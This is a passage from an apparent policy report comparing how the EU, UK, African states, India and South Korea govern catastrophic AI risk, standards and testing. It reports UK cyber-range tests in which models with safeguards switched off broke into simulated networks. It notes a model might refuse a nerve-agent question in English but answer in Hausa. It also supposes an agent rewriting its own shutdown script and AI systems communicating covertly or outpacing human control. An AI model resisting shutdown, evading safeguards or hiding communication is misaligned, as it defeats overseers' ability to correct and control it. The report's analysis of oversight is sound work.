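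| At what level? | Mostly for the provider to choose and justify | Duties start at 10<sup>25</sup> operations; the developer decides what risk is acceptable |
| Who checks? | The provider or an outside body before sale, then national authorities | The developer, then the AI Office |
| What follows a failure? | No lawful sale, withdrawal or a fine, once the rules apply | More safeguards or no release under the code; withdrawal or a fine under the Act |

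The European answers are more complete than those of any national plan, mainly because a law backs them. The third answer is the weakest in both columns. The threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations determines which developers have duties, but does not limit what their models may do. Two developers could get the same result on a bioweapons test and disagree about whether the risk was acceptable, as long as each could defend its reasoning to the AI Office. The AI Office can challenge a poor justification, so developers have less freedom than under a purely voluntary policy. Over time, its decisions could establish a common limit, but developers do not yet have one to consult.

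### Do companies write the rules on rights?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominate the writing of AI standards. It argued that the public should know which experts draft these standards and whom they work for, because the standards will affect fundamental rights. It also wanted the Commission to ensure a better balance of interests and to have minutes and working documents published.

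The Commission replied that drafting technical specifications takes industry expertise and that companies will be their main users. It cited a survey in which more than half of the experts in JTC 21 were independent or came from civil society, public authorities or academia. It also pointed out that a small-business association leads the group working on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and that the EU gives grants to organisations that represent consumers, workers and the environment. The Commission can refuse to cite a bad standard, and member states or the European Parliament can object to one it has cited.

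These are real safeguards, but the survey is weaker evidence than it seems because it counts participants without measuring their influence. A company can pay an engineer to attend every meeting for years, while a charity struggles to send anyone. The Commission acknowledged that the funded groups have difficulty with the length and cost of the process, and that the environmental coalition mostly just follows the work. Outsiders also can't check the figures, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and its code of conduct forbids participants to reveal one another's affiliations without consent.

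The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before it approves them. The Ombudsman still urged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open. That emphasis seems right because the EU's highest court ruled in 2024 that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and citizens can reasonably expect to know who drafts their laws.

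Even a better-balanced committee might leave each provider to decide, subject to discrimination law, how much more often its hiring tool may wrongly reject women than men. The Act contains no figure, and the Joint Research Centre expects the standards mainly to govern how a provider chooses its measures.

### Is a code a weak substitute for a standard?

The Commission presents the code as a practical tool similar to harmonised standards, but according to the European Parliament's briefing, only a standard brings a presumption of compliance. The Act allows for harmonised standards on general-purpose models, but by October 2026 the Commission had not asked for any.

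Without this presumption, companies get less legal certainty in return for signing, but the public may benefit. A presumption would require the AI Office to prove that a developer's safety work was inadequate, even though the developer knows far more about its model than any official does. For catastrophic risk, it makes more sense to leave the burden of proof on the developer.

A more serious criticism is that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. The Future Society and two other organisations made this point in a letter to EU leaders in November 2026, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. As Uuk reports, they asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computation and test results. They also urged the Commission to follow up its questions, if necessary, with its other powers, including its own evaluations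 of models, fines and removal from the market.

Turning the code into a standard would not solve that problem, because someone would still have to run the tests again or inspect the computing records. It would also be slow. The code's safety chapter took nine months to draft, while the first harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on the relatively familiar subject of quality management, took almost three and a half years from request to citation. At that pace, a frontier-model standard requested today would arrive in the spring of 2030.

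## The United Kingdom: from a sentence on non-aligned AI to a testing institute

The British government put catastrophic risk into its national AI strategy in September 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. The *National AI Strategy* says the government takes "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. Artificial general intelligence usually means a system that can match people at most intellectual work, and a non-aligned one would pursue aims its makers did not intend. The sentence therefore concerns loss of control, although the strategy does not use that term.

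Two of the strategy's actions followed from it, neither with a deadline. The Office for AI, which then ran AI policy, was to coordinate a cross-government assessment of long-term risks. Officials were also to work with defence, security and research experts to learn how to "anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks".

### Two programmes in one strategy

A few pages earlier, the same chapter sets out a more detailed programme on technical standards. The government expected standards to help British companies innovate, trade and comply with the law. It also expected them to support safety, but its examples were standards for accuracy, explainability and reliability. The British Standards Institution (BSI) was already leading international work on terminology, data and bias, and the strategy mentions ISO/IEC 42001, which was then in preparation.

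The government planned a pilot AI Standards Hub to coordinate British participation in this work. It opened in October 2022 under the Alan Turing Institute, with BSI and the National Physical Laboratory as partners. The hub helps people find standards and take part in drafting them, but does not write any itself.

The government also wanted an industry in AI "assurance", meaning audits, certification and other services that let outsiders judge whether a system is trustworthy. It thought Britain could excel at this because of its strength in law and professional services.

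The strategy does not mention catastrophic risk in its pages on standards, or standards in its pages on long-term risk. The closest link between the two is a research programme whose work on AI theory was supposed to support safety. The gap was understandable in 2021, when nobody could have set a pass mark for a danger that no existing system posed. But the government could have asked the hub to work out what a future standard would need to measure.

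The strategy's approach to regulation also left a gap for general-purpose models. The government had relied on existing regulators, such as those for medicines and finance, because it thought detailed rules had to address particular harms and uses. That works for software that reads X-rays, but a general-purpose model belongs to no single sector. The strategy lists issues falling between regulators as a weakness. The Conservative government nevertheless kept the approach and decided not to legislate, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

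### From Bletchley to the AI Opportunities Action Plan

Two years later, Britain set up an institution for catastrophic risk. In November 2023 it also hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration along with the EU. The declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, but it was not binding and set no limits. China's signature is further evidence that the Shanghai action plan's omission of these dangers was deliberate.

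Prime Minister Rishi Sunak set up the AI Safety Institute in the same month. The Independent quotes him as saying it would explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to "the most extreme risks of all". According to Meyer (2025), the institute focuses mainly on chemical and biological weapons and loss of control, and partly on bias and misinformation.

Labour won the 2024 election with a manifesto that promised binding regulation of the companies developing the most powerful models, but its AI strategy emphasised the technology's opportunities. Matt Clifford, who chairs a government research agency, wrote the government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (January 2025), which lists the institute among Britain's strengths. A minister told Parliament, "We have led the world on AI safety," and then spoke of Britain's responsibility to lead in "seizing the opportunities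 of AI".

The plan has 50 recommendations, and those on safety are mostly about funding and markets. According to HTN (2025), a health technology news site, they include prioritising extra funding for the institute's work on systemic safety and looking for ways to expand the domestic AI safety market. Expanding the market continues the 2021 programme on assurance and would give companies more auditors to choose from, but it would not set a threshold for how much help with a pathogen is too much. In the foreword to the UK government's progress report a year later, Prime Minister Keir Starmer promised "the highest standards of safety", using "standards" in its everyday sense rather than to refer to any technical document.

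### Bias leaves the remit

On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days later (UK government, 2025), the minister said the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which the minister said others were addressing.

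Fortune (2025) reported that Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, insisted its focus had been on security from the start. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was "deeply concerned".

A narrower remit is defensible because measuring bias and testing for weapons knowledge take different skills. How much is lost depends on whether another body with comparable funding and expertise tests the same models for bias. All of Kyle's examples involved people using AI to do harm. None involved loss of control, but the institute kept working on it. Its first public overview of its results covered autonomous behaviour, along with cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, safeguards and influence on people, according to the UK government's *Frontier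 AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

### Tests in place of standards

That overview, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, appeared in December 2025. By then the institute had tested more than 30 models over two years, but had shared its results mainly with government and AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. On average, models completed just over 10 per cent of apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks in early 2024 and 50 per cent by the time of the report. Performance in some areas was doubling every eight months.

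The institute also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks for a model to break into. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a small and weakly defended network. The institute then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted way in.

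On 1 December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs without human help. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

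The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The result therefore doesn't mean that a customer could use the public version to break into a real company. It is better evidence of what someone could do with a stolen or jailbroken model.

Zero Energy also shows why an institute can be more useful than a standard here. If a standards committee had chosen The Last Ones as the official test in April, the test would have been too easy by December. Zero Energy may already be too easy, since a range that a model always solves can show little about its successor except speed and cost. The institute can build a new range in months, whereas the first European standard for the AI Act took over three years.

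A test result alone does not settle whether a model is too dangerous to release. The institute said its findings supported OpenAI's rating of both models' cyber capabilities as "Critical" on the company's own scale.

### When a model does badly

A worrying test result doesn't automatically lead to action. The UK government (2025) said when announcing the Trends Report that the institute helps companies find and fix vulnerabilities before their systems are widely used. This works well for weak safeguards, which developers also want to fix. A model's skill at breaking into networks is harder to deal with because it is a capability, not a fault. The developer could limit access to the model or delay its release, but the institute can't require either.

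OpenAI had already released GPT-6.2 Astra when the institute published its December results. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience. This was sensible advice, but it left the work to the organisations that might be attacked.

| Question | Standards programme of 2021 | Testing by the institute |
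|---|---|---|
| Which harm? | Mostly unreliable, opaque or biased systems | Cyberattacks, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour |
| What is the measure? | Accuracy, explainability and reliability, with most standards still to come | Success at set tasks, such as breaking into a simulated network |
| At what level? | None | None of its own; companies have their own ratings |
| Who checks? | Private auditors and certifiers | The institute, if the developer cooperates |
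| What follows a failure? | Nothing by itself | Advice and help with repairs |

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a similar conclusion in November 2026. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises the institute's work but points out that the institute is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, hear about incidents, or get a company to act when they disagree about safety. The committee found ten gaps in the British framework, including no risk thresholds, no legal power to obtain access to models, and no power to halt their deployment.

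The promised bill was supposed to deal with at least part of this. In January 2025 the government planned to consult on the most powerful models that spring and intended to give the institute a legal basis, according to A&O Shearman, another law firm. Almost two years later the government does not appear to have introduced a frontier AI bill, and the committee confirmed that the country had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that in October 2026 ministers were still struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

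The bill that the government does promise to pass is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would set tougher rules for essential services, data centres and IT providers, and require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office. It would make hospitals and power companies harder to attack without restricting the models that attackers use.

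One argument for keeping the institute voluntary is that companies may be more open with a research partner than with a regulator that can fine them. Another is that most leading developers are American or Chinese, and the committee acknowledges that they are beyond Britain's jurisdiction. But the EU has the same problem and regulates them anyway, as a condition of selling in its market. A law could also leave the testing to the institute and give another body the power to act on the results.

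### An international network that agrees on methods

Testing institutes in different countries have begun to agree on how to test, which is a step towards shared standards. Their network began in November 2024 and has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, represented by CAISI. China, which signed the Bletchley Declaration, is not a member.

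In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. According to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, the new name reflects an emphasis on rigorous and comparable evaluation over "institutional safety frameworks". The network's British and American members had already dropped "safety" from their own names.

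In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement in the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed, among other things, that evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, report their methods so that others can repeat it, state how uncertain the results are, and allow for different languages and cultures. NIST (2026) called the consensus "preliminary" and noted that it closely matched American work.

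The members left five questions open, including whether every test should rest on a "risk model", an explanation of how the measured ability could lead to real harm. Ziosi and colleagues found that company policies often lack such an explanation too.

In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance document. *Best Practice* (2026) covers automated tests, in which software, often another language model, marks a model's answers. It gives practical advice on choosing a benchmark, checking the automatic marker against human judgement, and drawing out a model's best performance. That last step matters when testing for dangerous capabilities, because a model may be able to do more than it shows under default settings.

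The guidance leaves out most of what a test for catastrophic risk would need. It does not cover:

- attempts to break through safeguards;
- tests of AI agents;
- "propensity" tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way;
- uplift studies;
- the interpretation of results.

The invented bioweapons clause in the first section depends on an uplift study and an interpretation of its result. A developer whose agent rewrites its shutdown script would need a propensity test. Starting with the easier methods is reasonable, and the network plans to look at agents next, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). So far the network's members have agreed on how to measure an ability but have not said how much of it is acceptable.

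### The institute turns to standards

Five years after the national strategy, the UK brought together its work on severe risk and its work on standards. On 12 October 2026 the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out plans to work with developers on practices that "could later inform formal technical standards". The institute wants to cover model development as well as release, because risks now emerge earlier. It said it was not trying to impose requirements on developers.

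The next month, the institute warned Prime Minister Andy Burnham in a letter that if development continued as it was, AI might outpace people's ability to supervise and control it. It stressed that this was highly uncertain. Burnham read the passage to a committee of MPs on 30 November. Liam Byrne, one of the MPs who questioned him, published a transcript as *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

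Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027. He proposed four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

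The institute is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami. Incident reporting would be the easiest guardrail to turn into a standard, since California and the EU already have reporting deadlines to copy. The hardest is ensuring that people can stop a model, which is also the guardrail that addresses the 2021 strategy's concern about non-aligned AI. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute says that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. A standard could require developers to test whether people can stop a model, but nobody yet knows how to show that a more capable successor would pass.

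## Countries with smaller AI industries: African states, India and South Korea

Most governments have no leading AI developer at home and, like Britain, face the problem of overseeing foreign companies' models, usually with much less money and expertise. When African governments discuss AI safety, they mostly mean disinformation, privacy and bias. India lists loss of control among the risks of AI but relies largely on voluntary measures. South Korea went further by passing a legal requirement for the largest models, although its government believed in January 2026 that no existing model met the conditions for the requirement to apply.

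### What African governments say about AI safety

*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) examines 35 speeches, press releases and public statements from ten African governments and the African Union, issued between 2023 and 2026. It also examines the AI strategies or policy frameworks of 13 countries and the African Union. Most African states have no such document, so the study covers the continent's most active governments.

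The paper divides AI safety into two kinds. "Proximate" safety concerns harms from systems already in use, such as disinformation, election manipulation, surveillance, algorithmic bias and cybercrime. "Structural" safety concerns longer-term dangers that no country can handle alone: a few states or companies gaining too much power through AI, weaker democratic accountability and human oversight, and advanced systems that pursue goals at odds with human welfare.

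This division only partly matches the first section's definition of catastrophic risk. The structural category would include loss of control, but it also includes dependence on foreign technology. Neither category includes biological or chemical weapons, so the study cannot show whether any African strategy mentions them.

Iluobe and Selvan read each document in full because the collection was too small and varied for software to find reliable themes. They rated the strategies on tone, emphasis on development, safety, and how detailed the planned institutions were. They also sorted governments by their speeches and statements. "Development Champions" mostly promote growth, "Governance Advocates" stress ethics and regulation, and "Strategic Balancers" do a good deal of both.

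| Government | Safety in the strategy | Safety in speeches and statements | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | High | High | Governance Advocate |
| Nigeria | High | Medium | Strategic Balancer |
| African Union | Medium-high | Medium-high | Governance Advocate |
| Kenya | Medium-high | Medium-high | Governance Advocate |
| Ghana, Rwanda | Medium-high | Medium | Strategic Balancer |
| Ethiopia | Medium-high | Low | Development Champion |
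| South Africa | Medium | Medium-high | Governance Advocate |
| Côte d'Ivoire, Zambia | Low | Low | Development Champion |
| Benin, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal | Low | Not covered | Not covered |
| Uganda | Not covered | Low | Development Champion |

All 14 strategies received the highest rating for their emphasis on development. Nigeria, for example, links AI to its ambition to become a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wants to be a hub for the continent.

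Where African AI strategies address safety, they concentrate on disinformation, data privacy, algorithmic bias, cybersecurity and jobs. Nigeria's strategy includes a formal framework for assessing risks. Kenya's covers job losses, the power of large platforms and "data colonialism", a term for foreign control and exploitation of a country's data. The African Union's Continental AI Strategy acknowledges the need for governance and regulation, but the paper found that structural safety was still peripheral to African policy.

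### How much weight the scores can bear

The safety score combines ethics, governance and risk management, so a strategy with a long chapter on fairness could score well without mentioning loss of control. Iluobe and Selvan say they distinguished proximate from structural safety, but their tables give only one score for both. Their finding that structural risks are largely missing therefore rests on their written summary, which quotes little from the documents.

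They also do not report whether two people scored the documents separately or how often their scores matched. Another reader could easily rate a "medium-high" strategy as "medium". The study uses an average of only about three speeches and statements per government, so a single speech to investors could change a country's rating. The researchers acknowledge that what officials say depends on the occasion, and that they excluded some material because of language problems.

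The text and the tables are not always consistent. The text groups Ethiopia with countries that focus much more on adopting AI than on safety, yet its strategy scores medium-high. Ethiopia's speeches score low, which may explain the description, but the paper does not explain how the two were weighed. The text highlights South Africa's emphasis on governance, although its strategy scores below those of Nigeria, Ghana and Rwanda, three countries that the text calls intermediate.

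Kenya's concerns about platform power and data colonialism closely resemble the concentration of power and technological dependence that the study treats as structural safety issues. If the passages on those concerns count, structural safety is less absent than the study suggests.

These problems make the ranking of countries unreliable, but they affect the broad pattern less. Even if platform power were classified as structural, Kenya's strategy would still lack a plan for dealing with an AI system that resists shutdown. Iluobe and Selvan also found few of the institutions, monitoring systems and international commitments that longer-term risks would require. Qiao and colleagues found that most of the 24 countries they assessed were weaker in technical safety and evaluation than in institutions.

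### Is it reasonable to put near-term harms first?

Scarce resources are the most obvious explanation for the pattern. A government may decide that AI safety can wait when its country is short of clinics and electricity. Many governments also hope AI will let them catch up by skipping stages of development, as mobile phones did, so they may see safety rules as an obstacle.

Near-term harms are also easier to govern. They fit existing laws on privacy or elections and, unlike a future loss of control, they already have identifiable victims, such as politicians impersonated in deepfakes. During Kenya's 2022 elections, for instance, altered audio clips and social media bots helped to inflame ethnic tensions.

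Iluobe and Selvan suggest that large technology companies are also partly responsible, citing research that these companies influence which issues governments prioritize. This is their least supported explanation, because they don't trace any particular omission in the African documents to a company.

There is a good case for the governments' priorities. African countries account for less than 0.5 per cent of the world's production of machine learning and large language models, according to one cited figure. If Zambia announced a limit on how much a model may help with a pathogen, it would have no domestic developer to apply the limit to, and foreign developers might ignore it. An official can probably do more good by working on election deepfakes.

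The paper responds that the trade-off between safety and innovation is "largely artificial", and that the most important risks for Africa are already present. The second point is a good argument against postponing all work on safety. But it doesn't show that governments should pay more attention to structural risks, because disinformation and job losses are the near-term harms that governments already discuss.

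The argument about timing is stronger. Governments are choosing infrastructure and standards now, and those choices will be hard to reverse. Countries that stay out of the discussion may also end up with rules that do not suit them. Research by Ireri and colleagues found that safety evaluations designed elsewhere do not transfer reliably to African settings, partly because so many languages are spoken there. A model that refuses a question about nerve agents in English might answer it in Hausa, and an African testing institute would be well placed to check. Kenya is so far the only African member of the international network of testing institutes.

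A country without a frontier developer can also regulate foreign ones, as the EU does. 김 (2026), in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, reports that Australia plans to require independent evaluations and incident reports from frontier AI companies and to create a dedicated regulator. The Australian government said OpenAI had told it in September 2026 that an AI agent had broken into a government website. But Australia is a rich market, and a developer might leave a small, poor one rather than comply. African governments would have more bargaining power if they agreed on common requirements, perhaps through the African Union.

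### India: standards for deepfakes and a passage on loss of control

India has a larger AI industry. The government is supporting four start-ups building national models, and it subsidises access to more than 38,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train and run AI. A committee appointed by the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology set out the country's approach in the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). One of the guidelines' seven principles is "Innovation over Restraint", meaning that responsible innovation takes priority over caution, all else being equal. The committee saw no need for a separate AI law at this stage. It wanted existing regulators, such as the central bank, to govern the uses of AI in their sectors rather than the underlying technology.

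India's guidelines call for common standards on content authentication, data integrity, cybersecurity, fairness and other subjects. The government's summary, the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), lists publishing them as a medium-term task and gives no year. The most developed proposal is for experts to write global standards for checking whether AI made or altered content. India's AI Safety Institute is supposed to draft standards and test methods, so it could write a standard for dangerous capabilities, but the committee did not ask for one.

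The committee also wanted a method of assessing risk that reflects Indian conditions. Some of its examples would be easy to miss in a European or American framework. AI that reads medical scans could reveal the sex of a foetus and help people evade India's ban on sex-selective abortion, so the committee recommended a review of the relevant law. It also highlighted recommendation systems that exploit children's attention, and sexual deepfakes of women.

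India's guidelines propose a national database of AI incidents to learn which harms are common. Regulators could keep their own databases and make them interoperable by using a shared format, and organisations could report problems without fear of penalties. This would produce good evidence about deepfakes and biased hiring. It is less suited to catastrophic risk, because once the first serious case happens, it could be too late to learn from it. The guidelines cite a definition under which an incident has to lead to harm, so the database might leave out near misses, such as when an agent in a laboratory rewrites its own shutdown script and engineers catch it before it causes harm.

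Loss of control is one of the committee's six categories of risk, along with malicious use, bias, poor transparency, systemic risk and threats to national security. "Systemic risk" here means disruption from causes such as market concentration and geopolitical instability, quite different from its meaning in the EU's AI Act. The national security category covers disinformation, cyberattacks on infrastructure and lethal autonomous weapons. None of the six descriptions mentions chemical or biological weapons.

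The guidelines recommend that people be able to review and override AI at critical decision points. Because this fails when a system acts too fast for anyone to follow, as in high-speed trading, they suggest circuit breakers, automated checks or built-in limits for such cases. They also recommend regular testing, audit trails and procedures for reporting problems in critical sectors. The guidelines also warn that advanced systems might develop covert methods of communicating and work together in ways that cause a loss of control.

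The committee's approach is more practical than China's 2021 ethical norms, which do not consider what happens when people are too slow. But like TC260's 2025 framework, it recommends circuit breakers without a test to show whether they work on a system that resists them.

It is also unclear who would enforce the advice. The committee wants to "require" human oversight, especially in sensitive sectors, but Lokmat Times reported that the guidelines create no independent audits or new oversight bodies and rely on existing laws. The Press Information Bureau (2025) says enforcement remains with sectoral regulators. The central bank could therefore order a bank to install a circuit breaker, but there is no obvious regulator for a start-up's coding agent, a gap that Britain's sector-by-sector approach also left. The committee said some voluntary measures could become compulsory as the industry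 matures.

### South Korea's duty on the largest models

South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024 by 260 votes to 1, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026. Officials called the law's safety duties for frontier AI a world first, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026). The EU's duties on the largest models had applied since August 2025, so the claim holds only among individual countries.

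Article 32 applies to AI systems trained with more than a set amount of computation. The companies responsible must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) traces the article partly to the Bletchley Declaration and to SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill that preceded SB 53.

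A government decree supplies the conditions, and a system must meet all three:

1. its training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations;
2. it uses state-of-the-art AI technology;
3. its risks could have a broad and serious effect on people's lives, physical safety or basic rights.

The computation threshold is the same as California's and ten times the EU's. The 100-billion-parameter example model in the section on the EU would need almost 17 times as much training computation to reach it.

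The third condition is awkward because it depends on whether a system might be gravely dangerous, which has to be decided before the law requires anyone to assess its dangers. A developer that sincerely believes its model is safe could conclude that Article 32 does not apply to it. In the EU, by contrast, the developer has to rebut a presumption of systemic risk.

Jie reported that in January the government believed no model in Korea or abroad met the article's criteria. Park agrees that no Korean model reached the threshold but thinks a few American ones probably did. Park cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations for xAI's Grok 4 and 3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, but calls such figures speculative. The government may have doubted the estimates, or may have thought that those models failed one of the other conditions. Its assessment is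 nearly a year old and may no longer be true, since the largest training runs have tended to grow.

In practice, the duty would fall mainly on foreign companies. Large ones must appoint a representative in Korea, for example if they average at least a million Korean users over the last three months of a year. The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* names both companies as likely to be affected. A representative gives officials someone to contact about a dangerous model, which a government without such a law would lack.

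| Question | India's guidelines on loss of control | South Korea's Article 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Which harm? | Loss of control, especially in critical sectors | Open; the decree refers to broad harm to life, safety or rights |
| What is the measure? | None | Training computation for coverage; the company assesses the risks |
| At what level? | None | Duties start at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with two further conditions; no limit on risk |
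| Who checks? | Sectoral regulators | The company, which reports to the science ministry |
| What follows a failure? | Whatever existing laws provide | A corrective order, then a small fine if the company ignores it |

The maximum fine under South Korea's AI Act is 30 million won, about $20,300, which would not deter a company that spends billions on its models. For at least the first year, the ministry is not imposing fines and will investigate only in exceptional cases, such as a loss of life, according to the US International Trade Administration. Officials may extend this grace period. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* argues that the decree neutralised the law by delaying its consequences and narrowing its scope, and quotes ministry documents comparing the effect to a "regulatory moratorium".

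A grace period makes sense for start-ups that need time to learn new rules. It is harder to justify for the few very large developers that Article 32 could cover, because they already do similar work for the EU and California. The duty is also meant to prevent deaths, so waiting for one before investigating defeats its purpose.

### Bias in the Korean law

Separate rules cover "high-impact" AI in fields such as hiring, lending, healthcare and transport. In most of these fields, the ministry's guidelines narrowed the rules to fully automated systems, and in January the government said no Korean service qualified as high-impact.

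Park's main criticism concerns whom these rules protect. If a company develops a hiring tool, a start-up resells it and an employer uses it to assess a job applicant, the ministry treats the employer as the "user". The developer and the reseller must therefore protect the employer, but the applicant has no comparable protection. In the EU, the duties are meant to protect the applicant. A biased tool could therefore harm the applicant, who has the least power over it, while its makers protect the employer. Park sits on the presidential council that has asked the ministry to fix this.

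### Plans to change the Korean law

Park also wants the government to reconsider the computation threshold because it counts only training, while models increasingly gain ability from the computing they do when answering. A 50-member group has discussed changes to the Act since March 2026, and a smaller team began drafting in September, according to *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다* (이, 2026). The ministry planned to pursue the reform in the last quarter of the year.

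Members of parliament have proposals of their own, and 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August. One would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. This could remove the dependence on computation, though officials would still need a test for which models to designate. Another would require companies to set limits on an AI agent's permissions in advance.

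The presidential council has since adopted a more cautious principle, saying in November that rules for companies should clarify existing duties before adding new ones, according to 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*. It would support quick legislation if AI misuse created a real danger to people's lives or rights that existing laws could not handle. The council also set up a task force on superintelligence, which has until June 2027 to propose ten additions to the national AI action plan.

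## What studies of many countries' documents have counted

Several research groups have compared dozens of AI strategies and laws. Most listed themes and recorded which documents contain each one. This shows how common a theme is, which a close reading of a few countries' plans cannot do. But the results depend on which themes are listed, and most of the lists omit weapons and loss of control.

### Ethics in nearly every strategy

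Faveri and Bhasin (2026) made the widest search, in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*. They checked 205 states and found that 95 had a national AI strategy by the end of 2025. They counted only documents that were strictly about AI and covered the whole country, so a digital strategy with a chapter on AI did not qualify. After leaving out strategies that were not public or not in English, and counting updated editions separately, they had 74 national strategies. They also read three regional ones, from the EU, the African Union and the Nordic-Baltic countries.

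Faveri and Bhasin first read the documents for recurring ideas and turned those into a codebook. Then they read every strategy again and gave it a 1 or a 0 for each code.

| Element | Strategies, out of 74 |
|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 (96%) |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 (92%) |
| Building national capacity | 61 (82%) |
| Becoming an AI leader | 59 (80%) |
| Human dignity, or diversity and inclusion | Fewer than 35 |
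| Laws and regulation as an approach | Fewer than 30 |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 (31%) |
| National security as a goal | 15 (20%) |

Almost as many national AI strategies commit to ethics as to research funding. But Faveri and Bhasin call the commitment to ethics "substantively shallow" in many strategies, because fewer than half go on to mention human dignity or inclusion. They warn that governments may lose the public's trust if they adopt ethical language without following it up.

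That judgment is fair to the texts but is a weaker guide to what governments do. For example, Faveri and Bhasin found that the European Commission's regional strategy puts less emphasis on human rights as a goal than the member states' strategies do. But their sample did not include the AI Act, which contains the EU's main protections against biased or unsafe AI, because it is not a strategy.

The codebook has several codes for safety and standards, such as "Safe and Responsible AI", "Develop AI Standards" and "Addresses Safety and Ethical Risks". Faveri and Bhasin's written findings give no totals for these, so ethics is the only one of the three subjects with an overall figure.

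The sample is also old for such a fast-moving subject. Of the 74 strategies, 51 date from 2022 or earlier, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year. The language rule also excluded some large countries, including Indonesia and Argentina. Faveri and Bhasin report that it excluded 11 strategies, although their own country list marks 20 as in other languages.

Azin and Zandhessami (2025), in *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies*, tested whether governments connect their aims to any means of achieving them. They listed 12 objectives, including ethical AI, and 10 instruments, including regulation and standards. Each pair received a score from 0 to 3:

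- 0 if the objective or the instrument was missing
- 1 if both appeared without any real connection
- 2 if the strategy implied a connection
- 3 if it explained how one would serve the other

A strategy that promises fair AI in chapter two and new standards in chapter five, and never links them, would score 1.

Economic aims had the strongest links, mostly to funding and new institutions. Ethical aims were poorly connected to regulation. This supports Faveri and Bhasin's finding by a different method, and the scoring was fairly consistent. Two researchers coded each document separately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 for identifying themes and 0.72 for scoring links. Kappa measures how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

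κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If chance alone would make them agree on half the items, a kappa of 0.78 means that they agreed on 89 per cent.

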